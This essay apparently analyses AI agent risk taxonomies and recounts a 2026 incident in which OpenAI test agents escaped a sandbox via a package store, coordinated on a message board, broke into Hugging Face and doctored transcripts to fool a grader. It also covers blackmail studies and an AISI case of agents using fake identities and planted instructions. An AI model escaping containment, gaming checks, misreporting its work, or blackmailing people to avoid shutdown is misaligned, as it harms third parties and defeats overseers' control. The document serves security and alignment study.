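The example on the slide has no attacker. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a production database. Sotiropoulos says the agent was carrying out a maintenance task it had made up, and that it then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion.

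Security companies explain the entry to their customers in different ways. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI10 Explained* treats it as the list's general entry for misalignment, including reward hacking, and as the threat that remains when no attacker is directing the agent. One of its examples is a support agent that closes tickets after giving partial answers, because the company measures how many tickets the agent resolves. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* also includes goal drift and scheming, but puts more emphasis on outside compromise as a possible starting point, and treats the entry as covering how the agent behaves after the compromise.

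Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a lesson for developers, follows a fictional agent called Indexer, which maintains a company's search index.

1. Indexer reads a document that looks like an internal memo. It recommends broad coverage and treats the number of people who use a document as the best sign of its value.
2. Indexer applies this to its own work. It starts following links to files outside the approved collections, which its permissions happen to allow.
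3. Other agents come to rely on the larger index, including one that certifies compliance.
4. Indexer ranks security advisories low because few people open them, and a compliance review misses a known vulnerability.

In the story, investigators find no exploit, no malicious code and no policy violation. Snyk calls the memo poisoned, but Indexer would have behaved the same way if a well-meaning colleague had written it and there had been no attacker. Snyk advises companies to preserve a suspect agent's context, memory and recent tool calls, because without them nobody can tell drift from compromise.

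Snyk also proposes a written declaration of what each agent is for, which software would enforce even where the agent's permissions allow more. Such a declaration could have confined Indexer to the approved collections. It would have helped less with the ranking, since ranking documents was Indexer's job. For that problem, Snyk suggests checking regularly that important material still turns up in searches. It admits that these declarations are an emerging practice and that most teams have never written one.

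### Microsoft's seven additions

Microsoft's AI red team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published a taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025 and revised it in June 2026. According to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, the first version relied on interviews, threat modelling with other companies and early experience. The failures that the announcement picks out from it include agent impersonation, memory poisoning and ways round human approval. The revision drew on 12 months of exercises against working agents and added seven categories:

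- Supply-chain compromise: a third-party tool or template contains plain-language instructions that change how an agent behaves.
- Goal hijacking: hostile instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent.
- Trust escalation between agents: a compromised agent lies about its identity or permissions.
- Visual attacks: images or hidden on-screen text carry instructions to an agent that operates a computer.
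- Session contamination: an adversary introduces data early on that biases later steps.
- Plugin abuse: attackers exploit the protocols that connect agents to tools.
- Capability disclosure: an agent reveals how it works, such as the names of its tools or the rules for when it asks permission.

The first six are attacks. Capability disclosure can happen when anybody asks the agent a question, but Microsoft lists it because the answer helps attackers plan. In many of the red team's most damaging attacks, the testers first had to extract such details, which they could often do just by asking.

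The full taxonomy may still cover failures without an attacker, since the announcement concentrates on what was new. The red team's method also explains much of the slant, because its members play the attacker and so mostly find attacks. They would be less likely to see an agent cheat on an ordinary task for an honest user, which is more likely to appear in records of everyday use. Zealynx recommends a test closer to that situation, in which an agent works under pressure to meet a target and nobody tries to trick it. The company sells such tests, but they do fill a gap in the usual red-teaming.

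Some of Microsoft's advice helps whether or not there is an attacker. Getting round human approval was the failure its red team exploited most consistently, partly by wearing reviewers down with requests. Microsoft advises developers to build approval messages from the commands an agent will run, not from the agent's description of them. This protects reviewers from an attacker's wording, and equally from an agent that misdescribes its plans without outside influence. Microsoft also recommends establishing each agent's identity with cryptography, but that does nothing about misbehaviour without an attacker, because an agent with a genuine identity can still delete the wrong database.

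### Cisco's category for autonomy failures

Cisco, which sells networking and security products, gave failures without an attacker their own category in 2026. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* calls them Agentic Autonomy Failures and divides them into three groups. Excessive Agency is acting beyond the authority someone gave the agent, for instance by skipping an approval. Goal Drift is quietly adding unauthorised work or substituting a different goal. Reward Hacking covers making work look successful by gaming a metric or getting round a check. (Cisco files part of the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face there.)

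Cisco classes misbehaviour as an attack if someone can identify an external instruction behind it. If a user, an attacker, a tool's output or a poisoned document introduced the new direction, the case belongs under Goal Hijacking. Cisco separates attacks from other misbehaviour because they need different controls. In the same revision, it merged prompt injection with jailbreaking because researchers often disagreed about which was which in the hardest cases. Willison has tried to keep those two categories distinct.

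"Identifiable" is a sensible condition, but it makes the category depend on the records. Investigators can file the case under Goal Hijacking if they still have the memo that Indexer read, but if someone has deleted it, the same behaviour looks like Goal Drift. Cisco's recommended controls include complete audit trails of messages, tool calls and the changes they caused, which would reduce this problem.

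Cisco has also written detailed rules for borderline cases. Reviewers look at the agent's whole run and distinguish a brief departure that the agent corrects itself from one that continues. If a user has to step in, that doesn't count as self-correction. Restoring deleted data may remove the harm label, but the agent's breach of its authority stays in the incident record. Under that rule, reviewers could not have dismissed the payroll ticket as a false alarm just because no data left the company.

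The lists lack a common vocabulary, as the Replit deletion shows. Sotiropoulos uses it as the example of Rogue Agents, while Cisco classifies it as Excessive Agency because the agent ignored an explicit freeze on changes. Both labels are defensible, but anyone adding up incidents from several companies would have to match their categories first. Cisco has also changed the meaning of its own codes. OB-002 stood for jailbreaks in the first version of its taxonomy and stands for autonomy failures in the second, so a count by code alone across both versions would mix attacks with cases that had no attacker.

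### Incidents that nobody instructed

At the start of 2026, the US standards institute, NIST, published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which lists three classes of risk from the models inside agents. One is attacks, such as prompt injection and poisoned training data, and another is backdoors deliberately placed in a model. The third is that "uncompromised models" may threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information by gaming their specifications or pursuing misaligned objectives. NIST thus kept the traditional aims of security but dropped the assumption that only an adversary can threaten them. Kenneth Biba's concern about who may change data would also, at least in spirit, cover an invented budget figure.

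In May, cybersecurity agencies from the United States and four allied countries published joint guidance on adopting AI agents. According to the newsletter TinyFish, the agencies told organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to prefer reversible plans.

The most precise treatment is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator has set. (CISA is the US agency for civilian cybersecurity.) The document's definition of an agent is close to the one in NIST's January request, so the practices also suit agents that companies already have, even though the title refers to super intelligence.

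"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an agent follows a planted instruction, the three agencies treat its action as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. They distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without anyone telling it to. A control incident can also involve no hacking, as when an agent makes an unauthorised payment or moves a machine.

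Opening the payroll file would probably meet this definition, if the company considered it significant, because the agent broke a company rule and nobody had told it to look there. The invented travel figure is a more doubtful case, because the agent was doing its assigned task in a permitted file and did not clearly break any limit on that task. The case of the OpenAI model that wrote itself instructions might be a "near-miss", the agencies' term for an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable risk of one.

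*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices, from preparation to telling the government and the public. Many come from ordinary security, with references to NIST's existing framework, and include least privilege and a short list of permitted network addresses. Others would make little sense against a human intruder. For example, the agencies tell operators to give an agent instructions that state the scope of its task and its rules of engagement. They also advise operators to restrict any channel through which an agent could copy its own model, and to expect that agents will often find and exploit badly configured settings.

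The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies add that it may apply to companies that deploy them. Parnes (2026) objects in a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that NIST's playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. The practices include a channel for reports from affected outsiders and coordination with them, but both are tasks for the agent's operator. A company that finds somebody else's agent in its network may at first see only an ordinary intrusion, and it cannot know whether anyone instructed the agent until the operator gets in touch.

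### Whether a security list should stop at attackers

OWASP and Microsoft could reply that a security list is meant to cover attackers, and that anyone who treats it as a complete register of risks is misusing it. Attackers, unlike most accidents, adapt to defences, which is a good reason to have specialists who focus on attackers. A top ten also has to leave things out. OWASP (2025) describes its agent list as the "most critical security risks" and "a clear starting point", and Microsoft calls its taxonomy "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist".

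This is a reasonable defence of Microsoft's seven additions. It suits OWASP less well, because OWASP's entries on Excessive Agency, Misinformation and Cascading Failures, and one version of its entry on Rogue Agents, all allow for harm without an attacker. A reader who sees an entry that mentions misalignment could fairly assume that the list covers the subject. Official usage does not limit security to attackers either. The US legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which the October guidance quotes, includes violations of acceptable-use policies and does not mention an attacker.

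The evidence that organisations treat these lists as complete is thin and indirect. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic Top 10 Survival Guide* (2026) turns the agent list into a "practical defense scorecard" for security leaders. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* tells organisations to start threat modelling with the ten entries before they deploy any agent, which is good advice if they then consider other threats too. OWASP announced a challenge that offers recognition and certification to organisations that put the list into practice. A scorecard or certificate encourages people to cover the ten entries but gives them little reason to look for threats outside the list. None of these sources identifies a company that overlooked a misbehaving agent because the list had no suitable entry.

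Entries can also drop out when another organisation adapts a list. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, part of an AI governance framework for the finance industry, links to six of the ten entries. The missing four are Rogue Agents, Cascading Failures, Tool Misuse and Privilege Abuse, whose definitions do not strictly need an attacker. The page may be unfinished, or the framework may cover these risks under other names, so the pattern is not good evidence of a deliberate policy.

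Even a company that stopped at OWASP's ten entries would have some protection against its own agents. Sotiropoulos recommends narrow access to tools, sandboxes, approval for individual actions and limits on how fast an agent can work. These measures restrain an agent regardless of why it misbehaves. Cleaning up prompts and signing messages between agents would not have saved the database on Replit. He also advises companies to log everything and its source, and to watch for agents that drift or use unexpected tools. Those logs would have filled the gaps in the payroll ticket, but the team would still have had to decide whether to call the agent's search Privilege Abuse, which points to the loose file settings, or Rogue Agents, which points to the agent.

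## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

OpenAI's staff faced this sort of choice several times in the summer of 2026. In July, agents OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to. Staff had seen early signs in May and June, but they did not connect their agents with the break-in until 20 July.

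Most of the agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a given software weakness into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the target software protects. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran the tests without the safeguards it uses for customers. Each agent was supposed to work alone, in a sandbox with no direct internet access. It could install software only through JFrog's Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own servers.

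### Notes in a package store

The incident began in training, with tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes an agent that, on 8 May, had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. The agent tried to get out through Artifactory and failed, but left a file there. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a different file left a note asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board.

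The agents built the board using a shared Artifactory login that OpenAI had given them. As with Cohen's virus, the system allowed each step, and the agents didn't exploit any vulnerability.

By 26 May, agents had also found a way onto the internet, partly by using information on the board. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and some cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI hasn't published how the team interpreted this or whom it told. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, the leaders who later handled the July outage were not aware of the board.

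Meanwhile, OpenAI started training a "highly persistent" experimental model on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk by the company. The model had access to Artifactory and could use messages left there by earlier models. This unreleased model later did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

### An alert with an innocent explanation

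On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert because something inside the research network was checking machines for open connections, which is often an early step in a break-in. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and to move through the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

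OpenAI hasn't explained this advice. One plausible reason is that the alert seemed to have an innocent explanation. Security staff who see this kind of scan look for an intruder, but here they found the company's own test, which was designed to make models hack things. An investigator could close the payroll ticket for the same reason after tracing the login to the employee's own laptop. The staff may also have trusted the sandbox to contain the models. But agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before the alert, and they kept using it until 4 July.

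### The outage and the repair

Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. As a result, their conduct was finally treated as a security incident. On 5 July, responders found a user account and plugins that nobody at OpenAI had authorised, and realised that someone or something had taken control of Artifactory.

They then responded as a competent team would to a vulnerability. They took the store offline, preserved its contents, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and built a new copy of the store. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which could then protect its other customers. The tests resumed on 7 July.

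Fixing a flaw and telling the vendor works well against an outside attacker, who then has to find another way in or pick another victim. Here, OpenAI itself restarted the same kind of agents on the same kind of tasks a day after telling JFrog about the flaw.

| What contributed | What the repair did | What happened after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw that gave agents control of Artifactory | Blocked it | Agents found other flaws |
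| A login that agents shared | Removed it from new runs | Agents left messages without logging in |
| The message board | Erased it, as a side effect of the rebuild | Agents built a new one on 8 July |
| Tasks that no model had ever solved | Nothing | Agents with these tasks dominated the new board |
| Habits the model had learned in training | Nothing | The same model drove the attack |
| No monitoring of the agents' reasoning during these tests | Nothing | The next alert came on 19 July |

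The repair itself did not hold for long. OpenAI dates the agents' first successful internet access after the rebuild to 00:06 on 8 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that the earliest runs in their data had started about three hours before that access, although other runs may have begun sooner. These agents looked for another route after losing one, which the payroll example had left open as a possibility.

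The responders deserve some sympathy, because they fixed a compromised server in two days and reported the flaw promptly. But the standard procedure didn't require them to ask why the agents had taken over the server, or whether the agents would do it again.

### Hugging Face looks for an attacker

Between 10 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort alerts, flagged the intrusion, and the company cut the agents off on 13 July.

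Three days later, Hugging Face announced the break-in in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company recognised that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion "end to end" and that the system seemed to be built on a framework for security research, but it wrote of an "attacker" throughout. It did not know which model the attacker had used and named only two possibilities: a jailbroken hosted model, which is a commercial model run on its provider's servers, or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Both imply that an outsider had directed the model at Hugging Face. The company did not mention the possibility that a developer was testing its own model and nobody had directed it at any target.

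Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and said it matched the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, also referred to an attacker.

Hugging Face contained the intrusion despite the mistake. It fixed the flaws in how it processed datasets, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and tightened the rules on what could run on its systems. These steps work equally well against a criminal, a criminal's agent or a stray test. Hugging Face also had some luck. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, had stopped running early on 12 July, but could not determine why. Some of the remaining agents noticed the lockout the next day. One took an error message to mean that the server was overloaded, so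 it decided to wait.

The wrong category probably hurt OpenAI more. On 17 July the company contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Neither side realised that OpenAI's agents were responsible. On 20 July, Hugging Face told OpenAI that its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. It isn't clear when Hugging Face's staff first noticed the name or what they made of it. If somebody had asked about it on 17 July, OpenAI might have stopped its agents two days sooner. Instead, on 19 July, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that they were able to read 956 stored secrets.

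### The credentials match

The attack on OpenAI's systems set off an alert on 19 July. This time responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs within six hours. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in, which is how OpenAI learned that the two companies were probably investigating the same event.

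In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called this "an unprecedented cyber incident" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. The actions it listed mainly concerned infrastructure, forensic work and reporting the new flaw to the vendor. The last item included alignment among several things to strengthen. By 23 July, however, OpenAI had locked down the research model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of that model. OpenAI was now treating the model itself as part of the problem, which the repair of 5 July had not done.

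### Why the agents did it

OpenAI's explanation has four parts: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals.

Its clearest example of reward hacking comes from training. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied the answer and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that went into the research model and found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more often as training went on, especially when their intended tools were missing or broken. OpenAI says that it tries to repair faulty training tasks but can't catch all of them at this scale. Like the memory errors behind Rowhammer, these faults are a security problem rather than tolerable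 noise, because a model can be rewarded for breaking in to get round them.

The tests also included impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible with the assigned vulnerability. If that is right, models had given correct answers to at least 70 tasks that they could not have solved in the intended way.

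The behaviour then spread through the message board. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of these ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. One agent paused because it thought an action would be unauthorised, but went ahead after another agent wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

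Under Cisco's rules, an agent that followed such a message would count as a case of Goal Hijacking, a type of attack. But investigators who traced the message would have found only another of OpenAI's test agents at its source.

Wijk and colleagues also corrected OpenAI's July statement that the models broke into Hugging Face to get test solutions. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

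OpenAI could have removed a motive to steal the answers by keeping them somewhere safer, but that would not have helped with agents that already had the answers and wanted their cheating to look honest. Some of them learned to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small tests of this trick. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated grader, not people, but an investigator who relied on the same transcripts could also have been misled.

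### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI chose the dates the outside investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. Their remit excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and how well OpenAI had responded.

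The investigators had far less access than METR itself had asked for. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to be able to run all the models involved and search the training data. Wijk and colleagues could not query the research model, though OpenAI had a good reason for restricting access and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, these removals left out nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

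The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do much of the analysis. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

Two organisations besides OpenAI have examined what the agents did from 8 to 13 July, with some reservations. The claim that training reinforced the behaviour still depends on OpenAI's own account.

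### Two sets of lessons

OpenAI's technical report has separate chapters of lessons for security and alignment. In the security chapter, OpenAI tells organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, which is one of the assumptions behind the word "attacker". But the next lesson is that "threat actors" may deliberately build groups of agents like these, so the chapter soon returns to outsiders who mean harm. OpenAI recommends several independent layers of protection, along with least privilege, isolation and strong authentication.

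The message board appears in both chapters. In the security chapter, it is described as "unexpected coordination among evaluation workloads", which better isolation should prevent. In the alignment chapter, OpenAI attributes it to training that rewarded agents for working together through an official tool, a habit they then carried over to settings without one. OpenAI now plans to train models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, and to reward them for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

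A company that followed only the security chapter could strengthen its defences while still rewarding its models for getting past them, and one that followed only the alignment chapter would leave flaws for criminals to use. OpenAI covers both in its incident response plans, where it concedes that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It promises rules on who must respond to signs of misalignment, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Unauthorised coordination between agents would be one of the triggers, so the observation in May would have prompted a response.

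### The case for calling it a containment failure

Many security professionals would say that the old categories worked well here. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written for the SANS Internet Storm Center before the August reports, accepts that there was no external adversary but calls the escape a "classic containment failure". On this reading, the agents used familiar methods with new speed and independence. The remedies are familiar too: isolating anything that runs code, keeping production credentials away from it, using credentials that expire quickly, and watching for machine accounts that behave like a tireless intruder. The article also advises readers to treat OpenAI's story as marketing until someone corroborates it. Wijk and colleagues have since corroborated the central events.

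Much of this is right. The agents would have found it much harder to reach Hugging Face without a route through Artifactory, and OpenAI later removed Artifactory from that environment. OpenAI also writes that the security fundamentals are as vital as ever.

Calling the incident a "containment failure" explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them tried. The agent that copied the software library did so inside OpenAI's own training set-up, so perfect containment of that set-up would not have prevented it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, mention similar behaviour elsewhere, by OpenAI agents that communicated through an old wiki and others that attacked a software repository. Each of these may also have been a containment failure, but when agents do the same thing through unrelated services, the models are a more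 likely common cause than any one service. Kapoor and Narayanan seek a middle ground between the cybersecurity community and the AI safety community, which they say has largely treated the incidents as an alignment crisis.

Isolation can make things worse if nobody fixes the tasks. The first agent to attack Artifactory in May did so because it had no internet access and its task required it. Stricter isolation will create more tasks like this unless someone checks that agents can still do the work, or trains them to give up when they can't.

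### Why it took until 20 July

OpenAI mostly blames poor communication. The team that noticed the board in May did not reach the people who handled the outage in July, which is probably the best explanation for the first few weeks. It can't explain the advice of 27 June, because those responders knew about the board themselves. Their knowledge then failed to reach the leaders in charge on 5 July. The category may have contributed to this second failure, because staff are less likely to pass on a finding that no team is responsible for. The US agencies' guidance on "control incidents" came about three months later.

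In May 2026 METR had published a report on 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by escaping from sandboxes. OpenAI had supplied models and information for the report. People at the company knew that agents could misbehave without an attacker, but the procedure for a compromised server did not reflect this.

A less charitable explanation is haste. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the opening of a *New York Times* report about two employees who warned top executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. If the report is accurate, executives had heard the problem described correctly and put the schedule first. The report relies on emails seen by the newspaper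 and on unnamed employees, and the excerpt in Marcus does not show whether the same pressure affected the responders in June and July.

Hindsight also makes the signs look clearer than they were. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it improved that monitoring after studying this incident. In August, OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could" have led to an earlier response, and in the summary published the same day that they "should" have. "Could" seems fair for May, when staff had seen one agent on a message board and some forbidden internet access, but "should" is the better word for 5 July, by which time they knew that test agents had taken over a server.

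The restart on 7 July probably mattered more than the advice of 27 June. Stopping the June run would have protected Artifactory for a while, but different runs attacked Hugging Face, using a model that had already learned the habits. If staff saw the problem as a compromised server, that would explain the restart well, since the server was no longer compromised. Pressure to finish the tests would explain it too, and the published evidence does not show which explanation is right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning, which is the evidence needed to tell. More may still emerge, but relations have soured. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that in October OpenAI fired safety team members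 who had been involved in the investigation, and three former employees published a letter responding to the allegations about them.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The alert about the 27 June scan was not a false positive, because the scan did happen. If that alert had counted as severe, responders would have been expected to pause the run even after tracing the scan to one of the company's own tests.

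## AI agents as insider threats

OpenAI's agents had to escape a sandbox before they could reach Hugging Face. Dishonest employees rarely have to break in, because their employer has already given them a badge and a login. Security teams use the term "insider threat" for harm done by someone with legitimate access to an organisation's systems. The term fits AI agents better than "attacker" in one respect, because companies give agents access on purpose. But much of insider-threat teams' work depends on facts about human beings.

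### What insider-threat teams look for

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. Moscow paid him in cash and diamonds for secrets he could access through his job. He searched the bureau's case database for his own name to find out whether colleagues suspected him. The database logged his searches, but nobody regularly checked the logs.

A firewall doesn't stop an insider. Insider-threat teams apply least privilege to employees and log what they do with their access. They also watch for warning signs, such as debts, a grudge or large downloads shortly before a resignation. Some use software that compares each employee with colleagues in similar jobs and flags unusual behaviour. Deterrence also helps, because most people don't want to lose their careers or go to prison. After an incident, investigators identify who had access and who had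 a motive, then interview those people. Fraud examiners traditionally look for pressure, opportunity and a rationalisation, such as an embezzler's belief that he is only borrowing the money.

Insider-threat programmes also cover people who mean no harm, such as a clerk who emails a spreadsheet to the wrong address. The agent that went looking for salary figures would still be an awkward fit, because it opened the payroll file deliberately but had no grudge against the company.

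### From employees to models

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, did much to popularize the label "insider threat" for AI. It compared a misbehaving agent to "a previously-trusted coworker or employee" who turns against the company. Google adopted the comparison in a June 2026 framework.

The researchers placed 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers in fictional companies, where the models could read email and act on their own. In the best-known scenario, the model learns from the emails that it will be shut down at 5 p.m. and that an executive is having an affair. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

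In another scenario, the models worked at a military contractor with secret blueprints. All 16 leaked confidential documents at least some of the time when the company's plans conflicted with their assigned goal, even without a threat of replacement. Some models also blackmailed the executive when the only threat was replacement by a newer model with the same goals. In the most extreme scenario, most models cancelled an emergency alert and left the executive to die.

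The researchers acknowledged that their scenarios were contrived. They wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and called the emergency scenario "extremely contrived". An agent in a real office could object, ask someone else or do nothing. We therefore can't infer from a 96% rate under these conditions how often office agents will blackmail anyone, but the result does show that the models' training had not ruled out blackmail.

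To check whether the models were only playing along with an obvious story, the researchers had Claude assess whether the situation was real. According to VentureBeat, Claude blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. This counts against the idea that models misbehave only when they think nothing is at stake. The evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment would provide, because Claude sorted the runs itself, and whatever made it judge a run real may also have made it more likely to blackmail.

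Explicit instructions, such as a rule against using personal affairs as leverage, reduced the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, but an employer would still be unhappy with an employee who followed such a rule only most of the time.

### What later models do in similar tests

Anthropic then changed its training. One method used a small set of chats in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma, and Anthropic reports that this method reduced agentic misalignment rates to zero. The chats contained no tools or blackmail, so the model had not simply learned the answer to this test.

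A 0% rate of misbehavior in a test may not hold when the model is less aware of being tested. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, mention an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% after its internal representations of being in a test were suppressed.

They also tried newer models in new scenarios. In one, the model is a research agent at an AI company, and it has objected to an experiment that would remove part of another model's ability to report on itself. The project lead has restricted its right to post objections, and the experiment starts that night. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. In one of the secret cases, it overwrote a file the experiment needed, filling it with zeros, then reported a successful run and admitted the change only when the lead asked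 direct questions. Kimi K2.6 made one secret intervention in 20 runs, and the other ten models made none in 200. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs but told the team.

These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the models, because Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario partly by trying versions of it on Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

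In 2025 the researchers said they had not seen this kind of behaviour outside experiments. By 2026 there was at least one real case. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a charting library, rejected an agent's code change, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

### Nineteen actions against strangers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a more serious case in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that agents had to break into, using 122 runs across seven models. The agents worked in sandboxes but had open internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

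In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these in one run, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five.

In the worst run, the agent chose a real open-source project that had nothing to do with the test. It researched the maintainers and proposed a change containing malicious code. It then created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. It also planted instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read them. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under another name.

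The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases people had only narrowly avoided it by being careful.

AISI noticed the behaviour on 28 July because data was leaving one of its machines through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. By then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days.

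AISI's explanation is that the agent was trying to finish its task. Unlike the blackmail study, this test had no 5 p.m. shutdown and no executive with a secret. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt made it look impossible within the rules, much like the broken tasks that triggered the OpenAI agents' behavior. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Someone who had prepared for an insider that acts to save itself would have been watching for the wrong thing.

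### Breaking a control and exceeding one's authority

A contractor who uses the office phone to swindle pensioners has exceeded his authority, but he has not broken a control in the way that someone who picks the lock on the server room has. The company gave him the phone, so a better lock would not have prevented the fraud.

The same distinction applies to agents. In a containment failure, an agent reaches something a barrier should have kept from it. In an authority failure, an agent uses its intended access for something its operator never permitted. OpenAI's July incident involved both, because the agents took control of Artifactory to get out and then attacked another company.

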